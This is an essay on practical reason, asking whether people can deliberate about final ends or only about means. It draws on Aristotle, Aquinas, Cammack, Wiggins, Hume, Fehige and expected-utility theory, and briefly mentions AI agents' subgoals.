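# Deliberation about final ends and means, and what it implies for AI agents' subgoals

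## Ends, means and what it is to deliberate

Practical reason is the capacity to work out, by reflection, what to do. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people can reason about the ends they pursue or only about the means of reaching them. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means and not about ends, and his readers still disagree about what he meant and whether he was right. Much of the difficulty comes from the vocabulary, because the everyday senses of "end", "means", "final" and "deliberate" are close to the technical ones but not identical.

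### Deliberation

Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, contrast practical reason with theoretical reason, which deals with what to believe. An astronomer who works out when the next eclipse will come ends with a new belief. Someone who works out whether to leave a job ends, if all goes well, with an intention to leave or stay. On the account Wallace and Kiesewetter think is arguably better, both people weigh reasons. The astronomer weighs evidence that something is true, and the employee weighs considerations for and against doing something.

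Deliberation is reasoning directed at deciding what to do. This definition covers choosing a train and choosing a career, and it leaves open whether anyone can deliberate about what to want in the first place. Aristotle used the word more narrowly. Deliberation is practical both because it concerns action and because it can move a person to act, though it doesn't always do so. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they ought to get back to a conference paper, which philosophers call weakness of will. Philosophers disagree about whether practical reasoning ends in a judgement about what one ought to do, an intention, or the action itself, but the dispute about ends can proceed without an answer to that.

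The word "reasoning" in the definition matters because people often change their minds without reasoning. On the usual view, as Wallace and Kiesewetter report it, a person who reasons starts from some attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, and forms or changes others by inference. But a man may stop caring about running because he has grown older or because his running partner moved away, without inferring anything.

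### Ends

An end is something a person or system pursues, under the description they pursue it under, whether or not it is worth pursuing.

An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, illustrates the clause about description. A man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, sends water up to a house, poisons the people who live there and, if his plan succeeds, changes the regime. All of these descriptions apply to the same arm movement. If asked why he is pumping, he will say that he wants to get water up to the house, and if asked why he wants that, he will say that he wants to kill everyone inside. The pumping presumably also tires his arm, and he may know it, but tiring his arm is not one of his ends. An observer who sees only the movement cannot tell which ends he has.

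The clause about worth follows the philosopher David Schmidtz. In *Choosing Ends*, he notes that ends could be defined as the things people ought to pursue, but he defines them as the things people do pursue. His definition is better here because if "end" meant "something worth pursuing", nobody could have a bad end, and the definition alone would settle whether reason can find fault with an end.

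An end can be an activity or a product. In Aristotle's example, the shipbuilder's end is a ship, which remains after the building is finished. A person who dances for the love of it aims at the dancing itself. Writers on the subject also sometimes call an action the end (lighting the room) and sometimes a state of affairs (the room's being lit), which is usually harmless.

A final end is one that someone pursues for its own sake, even if it also serves another end. It need not come last in time or be permanent. A child can want to finish a jigsaw puzzle purely for the sake of finishing it and have forgotten it by supper. Aristotle's test is whether people would still choose the end if nothing resulted from it. He says they would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even then, but that they also choose them for the sake of happiness. In his view nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything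 further, so he calls only happiness final "without qualification".

Aristotle describes a final end as something worthy of pursuit in itself. In the descriptive sense, a final end need not be worthy, so a miser who loves money for itself has money as a final end, even though Aristotle held that wealth is merely useful.

### The two-mile run

Schmidtz imagines waking up wanting to go for a two-mile run and asks what sort of end this is. The answer depends on why he wants it.

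Suppose he wants to be healthy and runs for that reason. The run is then a causal means, something a person does because it brings about a separate end, as taking a drug relieves pain. Health is separate from the run because he could run every morning and still fall ill, or stay healthy without running.

Suppose instead that he wants some aerobic exercise. The run is then a constituent of his end, meaning that its existence is itself part or all of achieving that end. Once he has run his two miles he has had his exercise, whereas any health the run may bring about is a later effect. Schmidtz's run is all of the exercise he sets out to get that morning, but often a constituent is only a part, as putting on a tie is part of putting on a suit, or playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. Making a salad can involve both relations. Candace Vogler, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of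 Philosophy describes in its entry on action, points out that buying the cress is a means to making the salad, whereas chopping the nuts is part of making it.

A person can be wrong about either of these two relations, and they call for different checks. Medical evidence about hearts, lungs and joints bears on whether running improves health. Whether a slow two-mile stroll would count as aerobic exercise depends partly on what aerobic exercise is.

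We can also choose between constituents of an end. Schmidtz could get his exercise on a stationary bicycle, and he lists questions he might ask himself: which is easier on his knees, which takes less time, and whether the noise of the bicycle will bother the neighbours at that hour. If none of this decides the matter, he can only pick one. Most of these considerations come from things he cares about other than exercise. He brings them in because "some exercise" is too vague an aim to act on until he decides what the exercise will be, a step philosophers call specification.

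Finally, suppose he wants to run two miles just for the sake of being out running. The run is then a final end. As far as he pursues it that way, it doesn't have to produce or amount to anything further, so neither of the two checks applies.

An end can be of more than one kind at once. A man may run because he loves running, because he wants to be healthy, and because the run counts as his exercise for the day. If a doctor told him that running did nothing for his health, he would lose one reason to run but might still go. So the fact that an end is useful for something does not show that the person pursues it only for its use. People who argue that everybody "really" wants just one thing, such as happiness, pleasure or status, often overlook this.

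The word "means" has a wide and a narrow sense. Brunero and Kolodny (2013), in *Instrumental Rationality*, observe that philosophers often count as a means anything that may help bring about an end. This wide sense includes causes (flicking a switch to light a room), constituents (playing a measure of the sonata), preconditions (registering for a conference one wants to attend) and the removal of obstacles (getting a vaccination that prevents an illness that would have spoiled the school year). In the narrow sense, only causes count. Suppose a woman who has decided to get some exercise now decides to go for a run. She has chosen a means only in the wide sense. If we use the narrow sense, it is tempting to say that she has been thinking about her end. So two philosophers can both say that we deliberate only about means and still hold quite different views.

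A means, in either sense, need not be an end. In Schmidtz's example, Bob needs a car to get to a concert and already owns one. Having a car is a means to attending the concert, but Bob does not need to do anything to get one, so it is not an end he pursues.

### The question in two parts

Anyone who keeps asking the runner "why?" will get a chain of answers. He runs to get exercise, he wants exercise for his health, and he wants his health, perhaps, so that he can go on climbing mountains. Aristotle argued that such a chain has to stop somewhere, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, desire would be "empty and vain". It stops at a final end. Each earlier link is justified by what it does for the next one, but Schmidtz points out that a final end cannot be justified this way, since as such it neither serves nor helps to make up any further end. If the man climbs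 mountains for the sake of climbing them, it is not obvious how he could defend that, or what he could have considered if he says he thought it through.

This leaves open whether people can reason about ends at all and, if they can, whether that reasoning is different in kind from finding means.

A man who takes up running for his health has acquired a new end by reasoning. Nobody disputes this, but philosophers disagree sharply about whether people can also reason their way to final ends. Bertrand Russell, in a 1954 passage that Schmidtz places at the head of his essay, held that reason means choosing the right means to an end one wishes to achieve and has nothing whatever to do with choosing ends. Yet according to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* (Sylvan 2020), many philosophers of practical reason reject the view that practical reasoning is always of means and never of ends. People's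 final ends plainly change over a lifetime, but that doesn't settle the matter, because they might change without reasoning, as tastes can. Those who think we can reason about final ends have to show that a person can get from one final end to another, or from none to one, through considerations that support the move.

Even if people do reason about their final ends, a philosopher can deny that they need a special kind of reasoning to do it. A student deciding whether to devote her life to medicine or music seems as clear a case as any of reasoning about a final end. But perhaps she has a broader end, a happy life, and is asking which career would bring it about or make up a good part of it. If this is right, she is reasoning as the runner did when he compared the road with the stationary bicycle, though about a much larger choice. To answer the sceptic, a defender of reasoning about ends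 has to find a case in which no further end guides the choice, or in which the further end is so indefinite that calling the rest a search for means explains very little. A happy life may be such an end, since it has little content until the student chooses what to fill it with.

Brunero and Kolodny imagine a madman whose strongest desire, for its own sake, is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for doing so. He forms the intention, so his desires, beliefs and intentions are coherent. If ends are beyond reasoning, a critic can fault his reasoning only for choosing the wrong button or hesitating to press the right one. She can call him wicked, but she can't say he has reasoned badly about what to aim at. The same applies to pointless aims. A cook who goes on chopping nuts after the salad is finished looks irrational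 because the chopping no longer serves any end, but if he now chops nuts for the sake of chopping nuts, that criticism no longer applies.

Those who hold that we deliberate only about means can still criticise some aims. Brunero and Kolodny warn against confusing their view with the view that no aim can be criticised. They describe a man who wants health above all but who, out of habit, intends to have a smoke. Even if his reasons depend entirely on his own strongest desires, we can criticise his aim because it does not serve what he most wants. This criticism relies on another of his desires, and the madman is a hard case because he has no stronger desire to appeal to. Those who say that reasons depend on what is valuable, whatever a person wants, can say that the madman has no good reason to press the button. But they must then explain how people find out what is valuable and how thinking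 about it could change what someone pursues.

The same question now arises about software that sets its own subgoals, the intermediate goals it adopts to reach a goal someone else has assigned.

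## Aristotle: deliberation starts from an end already assumed

The claim that we deliberate about means and not about ends comes from a short chapter in Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Much of the chapter covers what people can deliberate about at all. Aristotle sets aside whatever a fool or a madman might deliberate about. A sensible person, he says, does not deliberate about the diagonal and side of a square, which have no common measure, or about the solstices, the rain or the chance of finding treasure. No Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians either, because although people make constitutions, a Spartan can do nothing about that one.

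Aristotle says we deliberate only about what we can bring about by our own efforts, and only where the outcome is uncertain. Nobody deliberates about how to write the letters of the alphabet. People deliberate about medical treatment and making money, and more about navigation than about gymnastics, because they have worked out navigation less exactly. Aristotle counts what our friends can do for us as within our power, since their action starts with us. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, notes that in Aristotle's usage assemblies, juries and generals deliberate as well as private people, and that whoever deliberates must have at least two options and be able to take either.

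So deliberation in Aristotle's sense is only one kind of reasoning about what to do. It is working out what one can do oneself to reach an end one already has, when the outcome is uncertain.

### Working back from the end

"We deliberate not about ends but about means," Aristotle writes. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, an orator about whether to persuade, or a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They assume the end and look for a way to reach it. Aristotle describes the search in a few lines, which come to this procedure:

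1. Assume the end.
2. Ask what would bring it about. If several things would, choose the one that would do it most easily and best.
3. Ask what would bring that thing about in turn, and keep going back.
4. On reaching something one can do oneself, stop and do it.

The last step a person discovers in deliberation is the first one he takes. Computer programs that plan by searching backwards from a goal work in the same order. Aristotle says the inquiry ends when the person has "brought the moving principle back to himself", which means he has traced the chain of causes back to an action of his own. He then chooses, and Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

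Aristotle compares the deliberator to someone analysing a geometrical construction. Suppose a geometer has to draw a square inside a circle. She never questions this goal. She begins by imagining that the square is already there. Its diagonals would be two diameters of the circle, crossing at right angles. So she needs two such diameters, and she can get them by drawing any line through the centre and then a perpendicular to it. She then works forwards, drawing the line, the perpendicular and finally the four sides.

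The philosopher Callard extends the comparison with the square in the circle. A freehand figure that looks like a square does not solve the geometer's problem, because she has to construct the square by the rules. Callard argues that Aristotle's deliberator similarly has to reach health or wealth in a way that keeps it good for him, and wealth gained viciously is no longer good for him. She concludes that for Aristotle only people of good character can deliberate well. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, points out that Aristotle does allow that a weak-willed person can work out correctly how to get something that will harm him. Skill at the backward search is therefore not enough for deliberating well.

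The comparison with geometry is imperfect because the geometer's construction is certain to produce a square, while Aristotle limits deliberation to things that happen in a certain way only "for the most part". A doctor can therefore deliberate without error and still fail to save the patient.

When several means are available, the deliberator has to decide which is "best", and he often can't do this from the assumed end alone. If two drugs would cure the patient equally well, the aim of healing gives the doctor no reason to prefer the cheaper or less painful one. He has to consider other things he cares about, as Schmidtz's runner did when he thought about his knees and his neighbours. So even in Aristotle's procedure, a person who assumes one end may draw on several to choose the means.

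Aristotle says we give up the search if it runs into something impossible, as when we need money and cannot get any. Presumably he means we give up that line of search and try another if there is one. If there is none, we stop pursuing the end, but we need not think any less of it. Aristotle separates wish from choice on this point. We can wish to be immortal, or wish that a certain athlete would win, but we can choose only what we think we can bring about ourselves. Price describes the starting point of deliberation as a provisional intention, because the goal may turn out to be unachievable or "not acceptably achievable".

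The part about acceptability goes beyond what Aristotle says in Book III. Price bases it on a sentence in Book VI and calls this evidence speculative. If Price is right, deliberation influences ends more than the example of the missing money suggests. For example, a man who wants money to repair his house might find that he can raise it only by selling the house. He would then drop a goal he could have achieved, because the only means to it was unacceptable.

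### The coat

In *On the Motion of Animals*, a treatise on how the soul moves the body in humans and other animals, Aristotle gives an example of the whole search. A man reasons that he needs a covering, that a coat (many translators say "cloak") is a covering, and so that he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he ought to make a coat. For there to be a coat, there must first be B, and for B there must first be A, so he starts by getting A.

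Aristotle leaves A and B as letters, but suppose B is woven cloth and A is wool. The man assumes he is to have a covering, and he settles on a coat. A coat needs cloth, cloth needs wool, and a neighbour has wool to sell. He can walk to the neighbour's house this morning, so he stops deliberating and goes. Then he buys the wool, weaves the cloth and sews the coat.

Aristotle says that the premises of action are "of the good and of the possible". Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, takes this to mean that one premise is about something good and the other is about a way of getting it. The man's need for a covering is the premise about the good. The facts about coats, cloth and the neighbour's wool concern what is possible, and his deliberation consists of finding them. Nothing he finds out gives him reason to reconsider whether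 he needs a covering.

Much action involves no such search. In another of Aristotle's examples, a man wants to drink, perceives that something is drink, and drinks at once. His desire is "a substitute for inquiry or reflection", as it presumably is for most animals all the time.

### Why deliberation has to stop

Aristotle argues that we cannot deliberate about everything, because if we were always deliberating, we should "have to go on to infinity". He says this just after mentioning both ends and particular facts, such as whether this is bread and whether it is properly baked. The search for means starts from the end and can stop at such facts, because we settle them by perception.

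The argument about ends seems to run as follows. Every deliberation starts from some end. If each of these ends had to come from an earlier deliberation, that deliberation would also start from an end, which would need a still earlier deliberation, and nobody could ever begin. So people must have some ends that they did not reach by deliberating.

This is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't follow that some end is exempt from every deliberation. Compare two claims:

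- Every deliberation leaves some end unexamined.
- There is some end that every deliberation leaves unexamined.

Even if every deliberation leaves some end unexamined, it does not follow that there is some end that no deliberation examines. Similarly, each guest at a party may see someone whose name they don't know, even though somebody at the party knows that person's name.

It is easy to imagine a person for whom the first claim is true and the second false. In March, a violinist treats her music as settled and asks whether to keep living near her family. By October she has decided to stay near them, and she asks whether to keep playing. She assumes an end each time, yet over the year she examines both. She may have acquired these ends from her upbringing, without reasoning about them, but she can still examine them at forty.

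A defender of the stronger claim could object that she is reasoning in a circle, using each end to test the other, and that neither has firm support. This may be a fair complaint, but it assumes that support for ends runs in only one direction, towards a highest end. Aristotle does assume this. He thinks that people pursue everything else at least partly for the sake of happiness, and happiness for the sake of nothing further. If deliberation is always a search for ways to reach some further end, then nobody can deliberate about whether to pursue happiness. But this conclusion depends on the special position of happiness, and the threat of an infinite regress adds no support for it.

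Price notes a related regress. A person who had to think about how to deliberate before deliberating might never start. Aristotle avoids this by treating deliberation as something we do intentionally and rationally without first deliberating about doing it.

### Choosing an end from one level up

The doctor is an odd example, because doctors do sometimes have to decide whether to treat someone. In *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gives an answer that keeps Aristotle's rule. He argues that nobody chooses an end as such, because choice comes at the conclusion of practical reasoning and the end is the principle from which that reasoning starts. But the end of one activity can serve a further end, just as the principle of one science can be the conclusion of another. A physician does not choose health, because his work presupposes it, but someone with charge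 of a person's soul may have to choose between health and sickness, since bodily health serves the good of the soul and sickness may sometimes serve it better. Aquinas cites St Paul: "when I am weak, then am I powerful."

A surgeon planning an operation on an old man's knee assumes the end of making the knee work again. For the old man, that end was only one option, and he had to decide beforehand whether a working knee was worth three months of pain at his age.

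On this account, "end" and "means" describe the role something plays in a particular piece of reasoning, and most things can play either role. Aquinas asks whether counsel, his word for deliberation, is only about means or also about the end. The first objection he considers is that people are sometimes in doubt about ends and can inquire into anything doubtful. His account of choice suggests the reply that a person can settle a doubt about an end by deliberating if there is a further end to judge it by.

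Aquinas makes one exception for the last end, which is "nowise a matter of choice", just as the first principle of demonstration cannot be the conclusion of any other demonstration. He thinks there is only one last end, so all the others are open to choice at some level. As with Aristotle, the exception comes from what he believes about the last end. Somebody who thought that people have several final ends with nothing above them would have to say either that none of these ends is open to deliberation or that people can deliberate about an end without consulting a higher one.

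Richard Sorabji, a historian of ancient philosophy, held that for Aristotle we can choose ends so long as they relate to further ends, and that this relation makes choosing them rational. Cammack replies with a dilemma about happiness, which has no further end. If pursuing happiness is therefore irrational, so is pursuing anything for the sake of happiness. If pursuing happiness is rational, then a relation to a further end cannot be what makes a pursuit rational. Aquinas's ladder faces the same difficulty if only having a further end can make a pursuit rational.

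### "Means" or "things toward the end"

One way out is to say that people can reason about happiness itself by working out what it consists in. Aristotle might seem to rule this out in W. D. Ross's translation, which uses "means" for the Greek *ta pros to telos*, more literally "the things toward the end". Sorabji (1980), in *Aristotle on the Role of Intellect in Virtue*, argues that *pros* need mean no more than "related to". He also observes that Aristotle has people considering the manner of doing something as well as the means, much as someone might choose a tool and then how to use it.

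Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, holds that Aristotle's phrase "toward" an end covers both causal means to the end and constituents of it. This matters a great deal for happiness, which for Aristotle consists of many goods, among them health, friendship, honour and virtue. A person who asks how far friendship belongs in a good life is thinking about something "toward" happiness in Wiggins's sense, and also about what her ultimate end is.

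John Cooper, Terence Irwin and Martha Nussbaum read Aristotle in much the same way. Cammack disagrees with all three but reports that scholars have widely agreed on this reading for a couple of generations. Nussbaum writes that we can always ask of something like friendship whether life would be less rich and complete without it. On these scholars' reading, the doctor does not ask whether to heal while he is working out how to heal, but he must once have asked whether to become a doctor.

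The coat doesn't fit the distinction neatly. Wiggins lists a cloak, as a way of covering the body when one is cold, among the clear cases of causal means. That seems right if the man wants to be warm. But Aristotle's man starts from needing a covering, and a coat is a kind of covering rather than a cause of one. Wool and cloth are causal means to the coat, whereas the step from "covering" to "coat" settles what his covering will be. So Aristotle's own example of reasoning back from an end may already contain a modest step of the kind Wiggins is looking for.

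Wiggins also argues from Aristotle's remark that choices distinguish people's characters better than actions do. If choice concerned only causal means, a person's choices might mainly show how clever he was. Wiggins infers that choices express different conceptions of the end, and that a self-indulgent man's choices show his misconception of it. This is a reasonable explanation of Aristotle's remark, but not the only one. Price points out that for Aristotle every choice is both of something and for the sake of something. If we know that a man is saving money in order to humiliate his brother, we know a good deal about his character, even if he never chose that end.

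Much of the appeal of the Wiggins reading is that rejecting it seems to bring Aristotle close to David Hume, for whom reason serves the passions. Irwin argues that if reason can move us only by finding means to an end that desire has chosen, it cannot influence our choice of ultimate ends. This would fit badly with the importance Aristotle gives to intellect in a good life. But the Wiggins reading implies that Aristotle was wrong about his own theory. Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, quotes Irwin as saying that Aristotle is "wrong to claim that there is no reasoning about ethical first principles". That is a reason to look for another interpretation.

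### Whether ends are in our power

Cammack takes at face value Aristotle's statement that we do not deliberate about ends, but she denies that this makes ends irrational. Her reason is that deliberation, in his sense, is only one part of reasoning.

Her first objection is that the usual reading erases a distinction Aristotle draws repeatedly, in several works, between deliberating about the end and deliberating about "things toward the end." If the second includes deciding what is to count as the end, there seems to be nothing left for the first to mean. Her opponents can partly answer this. Someone working out what would make an amusing evening is not asking whether to have one, so she still takes the end for granted under that description. The answer is weaker for happiness. If everything that makes up a happy life is open to deliberation, then a person takes for granted only that she wants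 to live well, and it is not obvious that Aristotle would have insisted so often on something so minimal.

Cammack also argues from vocabulary. The Greek verb for deliberating is *bouleuesthai*, but Aristotle describes his own inquiries into happiness with other verbs, which mean to consider, contemplate, examine, search for or define. Cammack knows of no ancient Greek text in which anyone proposes to "deliberate about happiness". This is good evidence, but not proof, that the word did not come naturally to Aristotle when he wrote about such inquiries. As Sorabji notes, Aristotle also uses the verbs for considering and seeking when he describes what the deliberator does about means. Since Aristotle holds that all deliberation is investigation, his "searching for" happiness does not settle whether the search could also be deliberation.

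The most important part of Cammack's case is that Aristotle restricts deliberation to what the deliberator can bring about. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other main ethical work, he says that nobody chooses to be healthy. People choose to take a walk or sit down for the sake of their health, and whether they then become healthy is partly a matter of luck. Cammack argues that English translations obscure this when they say that we "choose" happiness for its own sake. Aristotle reserves his usual word for choice, *prohairesis*, for taking one thing in preference to another. For happiness he uses a different verb, which she thinks is closer to "pursue".

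Cammack also holds that a person cannot change the ends of human life. On her account, nature makes happiness the end of human beings and makes goods such as health and friendship parts of happiness. She grants that we can rank these goods and give one priority over another on a particular occasion, but she denies that it is up to us whether life would be poorer without friendship: "It simply would be." People can find out by reasoning what happiness consists in, just as they can with facts about the solstices. Cammack assigns this task to *nous*, the part of the intellect that Aristotle makes responsible for grasping ends, and to philosophy. Majithia argues similarly in *Function, Intuition and Ends in Aristotle's Ethics* (2006), but he assigns the task to wish, which he describes as a rational intuition more like seeing than step-by-step reasoning.

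Cammack applies the same idea to the doctor. Healing is part of what doctoring is, and no individual doctor decides this. A woman who becomes a doctor because medicine offers her knowledge, honour and a good income has chosen medicine as a means to happiness. Cammack thinks her opponents have confused the end of medicine with the doctor's own end in taking it up. She does allow that communities can change what a practice is for. She thinks a community can deliberate about practical questions such as whether assisted suicide is part of treating patients well, or whether cosmetic surgery counts as medicine, and settle them by law.

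On Cammack's reading, Aristotle leaves much open to deliberation. He attributes very few ends directly to human beings, only happiness and its parts, and the ends of the arts for those who practise them. Everything else we would ordinarily call a person's end, such as going running or having an amusing evening, is a means from that person's point of view, and he can deliberate about it. Cammack says that a man who loves money for its own sake and pursues it without limit has not made wealth his ultimate end, because he doesn't have that power. He has misunderstood what his ultimate end is. But if we describe ends simply as what people pursue, money is plainly a final end of his, and Cammack's argument that nature fixes the human end does not settle whether he could be reasoned out of it.

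Cammack also has a philosophical reason for thinking that ends must be beyond choice. If everything we aimed at were up to us, we could only explain our aims by saying that we wanted them. Deliberation needs to rest on something that the deliberator did not make. If the violinist is free to keep or drop both her family life and her music, examining each in turn does not give her that basis, and Cammack would presumably say that her reasoning is unsupported. But it may be enough that some things are good for people whether or not they choose them. That leaves each person free to decide which of those things to pursue.

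### Who makes the aim right

The passages hardest to reconcile with the view that reason sets our ends are in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle asks there what use practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is to someone who is already good. He answers, "Virtue makes the goal correct, and practical wisdom makes what leads to it correct." By virtue he means excellence of character, which people acquire by training and habit more than by argument.

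Jessica Moss takes this literally. Sapkota (2016) sets out her view before criticising it in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*. On Moss's account, repeated experience of acting well gives a person a general picture of such action as good, without involving the intellect. The intellect then puts this picture into a form the person can use in deliberating. It finds causal means and also works out what would be generous or brave in the circumstances, but it does not supply the goal. Moss can cite the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle says that there is no reasoning about the goal and that we must lay it down as a starting point.

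The sentence about virtue and practical wisdom may not support so strong a conclusion. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* argues that giving two things different tasks does not mean that either does its task alone. It offers the comparison that one part of the brain can regulate fear and another hunger even if the two parts depend on each other. A few lines later, Aristotle similarly says that virtue makes the *choice* correct. Virtue cannot do that alone, because choice results from deliberation, and Aristotle goes on to say that no choice is correct without both virtue and practical wisdom. Sapkota adds that Aristotle is supposing for the sake of argument that a person could be good without practical wisdom, which Aristotle later denies.

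Another sentence in Book VI seems to favour the other side. Aristotle says that good deliberation is correctness about what conduces to the end, "of which" practical wisdom is a true judgement. Wiggins cites this as evidence that discovering and specifying the end is a task for practical wisdom. But Bermúdez points out that "of which" could refer either to the end or to what conduces to it, so the sentence is also compatible with Moss's view. Even if it refers to the end, Moss can say that practical wisdom only recognises an end that character has already provided. Price bases his suggestion about ends that are not acceptably achievable on the same sentence, which he takes to mean that good deliberation may settle whether an end that looks desirable is worth pursuing in the circumstances.

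Bermúdez raises a more general difficulty for the view that character gives us only vague ends and reason has to fill them in. Aristotle's examples of starting points include healing, wealth and pleasure, which are much more definite than "living well". Aristotle also compares them to the starting points of geometry, which must be definite enough for theorems to follow. Russell (2014), by contrast, describes practical wisdom as the skills a person would need to make an indeterminate end more determinate in a beneficial way. Healing looks definite until a doctor has to choose between prolonging a patient's life and sparing her pain. Cammack would call these competing means to treating the patient well, but the doctor may find it just as natural to say that she is deciding what treating this patient well would be.

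Bermúdez concludes that neither camp can account for everything Aristotle says. He thinks the text clearly makes character, not reason, responsible for setting goals, but Aristotle also says that the rational part of the soul should guide the rest. De Sousa's 2024 dissertation, *Practical Reason and its role in determining the ends of action*, argues for a more limited role for full virtue, the kind that requires practical wisdom. On his reading, people without full virtue can still aim at fine things, but only those who have it can aim at them for their own sake.

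On Moss's reading, Aristotle gives reason little part in determining our ends. Wiggins and Cammack both think that people can reason about what happiness consists in, but they disagree about whether such reasoning is deliberation. It often is deliberation in the wide modern sense of reasoning directed at deciding what to do, because a person may inquire into happiness in order to decide how to live. Cammack could accept this and still maintain that Aristotle used *bouleuesthai* for something else.

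Wiggins and Cammack also disagree about what the reasoning can achieve. Suppose the student choosing between medicine and music decides that her life would be much poorer without music. On Wiggins's reading of Aristotle, she has been deliberating and has settled part of what living well will consist in for her. Cammack would say that the parts of a good life are the same for everyone, and that the student has either learned something about them or found a better way of getting them.

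## Instrumentalism: reason ranks means and leaves ends alone

Instrumentalists hold that choices of means can be more or less rational but that ends cannot. They can accept that people's ends change and that some ends are cruel or silly, but they deny that someone with such an end has therefore reasoned badly.

### Hume on reason and passion

David Hume gave the best-known argument for this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", meaning desires and emotions. Reasoning, he argued, discovers truths, either about how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or about matters of fact, such as what causes what. It can show that a belief is false because a belief represents the world as being a certain way. Hume thought that passions represent nothing, so no reasoning can show that a passion such as thirst is mistaken.

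*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin, 2001) quotes a passage in which Hume allows that we can call a passion unreasonable in two senses. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a woman mistakes the cat for a burglar and is afraid. Or we may act on a passion and choose means that will not achieve the end, because we have misjudged causes and effects. In both cases Hume blames the judgement. If no false belief is involved, he finds nothing to criticise, and he concludes that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason.

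The premise that passions represent nothing can be questioned. Fear of a dog seems to involve seeing the dog as dangerous, and a desire may involve seeing something as good. The dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* traces Hume's argument to his general views about how mental states get their content, so people who do not share those views need another argument.

Scholars also dispute whether Hume was an instrumentalist. An instrumentalist thinks it irrational to want an end, know the means and not take them. But a person who does this need not believe anything false, so it is hard to see how Hume could call it contrary to reason. *Practical Nihilism* reads Hume as holding that nothing could count as an argument that you ought to do something, which would rule out arguments about means as well. Hubin remarks that Hume seems not to be a Humean in the usual sense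 of the word. The philosopher Michelle Mason notes that writers use "Humean" for several distinct views, and suggests that this is partly because some of them want an opponent to argue against.

### Aspirin, stamps and coins

Russell made instrumentalism true by definition, which will not persuade anyone who uses "reason" more broadly than he did. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines the view in much the same terms but also argues for it. He qualifies it by allowing reason to favour one end over another where the choice affects how far we attain our ends overall.

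Suppose a man wants to get rid of a toothache. He knows that aspirin will work, that nothing else will, and that taking it won't interfere with anything else he cares about, yet he does not think it advisable to take one. Fehige says we would suspect that he had worse problems than the toothache. Another man correctly believes that taking an aspirin would fulfil no desire he has ever had or will have. If he asked why he should take it, we would struggle to answer. Whether someone has a reason to take an aspirin seems to depend on whether doing so would fulfil a desire of his.

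Fehige also appeals to tolerance. He thinks it would be presumptuous to call a desire to collect stamps rational and a desire to collect coins irrational. He thinks it would also be presumptuous to call a stranger desire irrational, such as wanting to count blades of grass, as long as the person has set her heart on it and her other desires don't suffer.

These examples are persuasive, but they don't establish the general view. The aspirin case suggests that wanting something can give a person a reason, but not that nothing else can. Stamps and coins are about equally worthwhile, so even someone who thinks reason can assess ends wouldn't expect it to favor one over the other.

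### Looking after what one cares about

On Fehige's account, acting rationally means, in essence, looking after the things that are dear to us as best we can. Something is dear to a person if the thought of it would please her when she was sober, undistracted and vividly aware of what it involved, or at least please her more than the thought of its opposite. She need not be thinking of it now. For example, a plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still holds his children dear.

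Fehige bases desire on feeling because a mere tendency to act does not seem to give anyone a reason. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. If the man has no wish to hear anything, it is hard to see what reason he has to turn one on. Hubin agrees that the disposition is not enough, but he would base reasons on what people value for its own sake, not on their feelings.

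Fehige's main argument goes from welfare to rationality. A person's life goes well, he argues, to the extent that she gets what she wants. Pleasure can't be all that matters, because otherwise we would do people a favour by connecting them to a pleasure machine in their sleep, even if they had vehemently refused beforehand. He also imagines a writer who struggles through her last months to finish a book she wants people to read after her death. Fehige thinks that someone who throws away the typescript the moment she dies harms her, although she feels nothing. He concludes that welfare is the fulfilment of desire, and that this includes pleasure because everyone desires pleasure. Since it is rational for a person to do what she believes is best for her, it is rational for her to do what she believes will best fulfil her desires.

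This argument depends on a close tie between reason and self-interest. Fehige denies that the tie makes people egoists, because a philanthropist's strongest desire may be to help others. But a mother who gives up her career to care for a sick child may think she is doing what is best for the child and worse for herself. If she most wants the child to be well cared for, Fehige would have to say that her choice is also best for her, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "best for her".

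### Utilities as inputs

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a formula for this view. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of the probability of each outcome given the act times the utility of that outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A rational person chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Utilities are numbers that represent how strongly she prefers some outcomes to others.

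Suppose Ines and Tom are each deciding where to spend a night in the mountains. They agree that the chance of finding other people is 80% at the lakeside hut and 10% at the ridge hut. Ines wants company, so she assigns company a utility of 10 and solitude 0. Tom wants to be alone, so he assigns the opposite utilities.

| | Lakeside hut | Ridge hut |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of company | 0.8 | 0.1 |
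| Expected utility for Ines | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Expected utility for Tom | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Ines should go to the lake and Tom to the ridge. They have the same information and choose differently, but both choose rationally. If Tom learns that a school party has booked the ridge hut, the ridge's expected utility for him falls to 0 and he should go to the lake. The news gives him a reason to change his plan, but he wants solitude as much as before. Nothing in the formula could show that he ought to want company instead.

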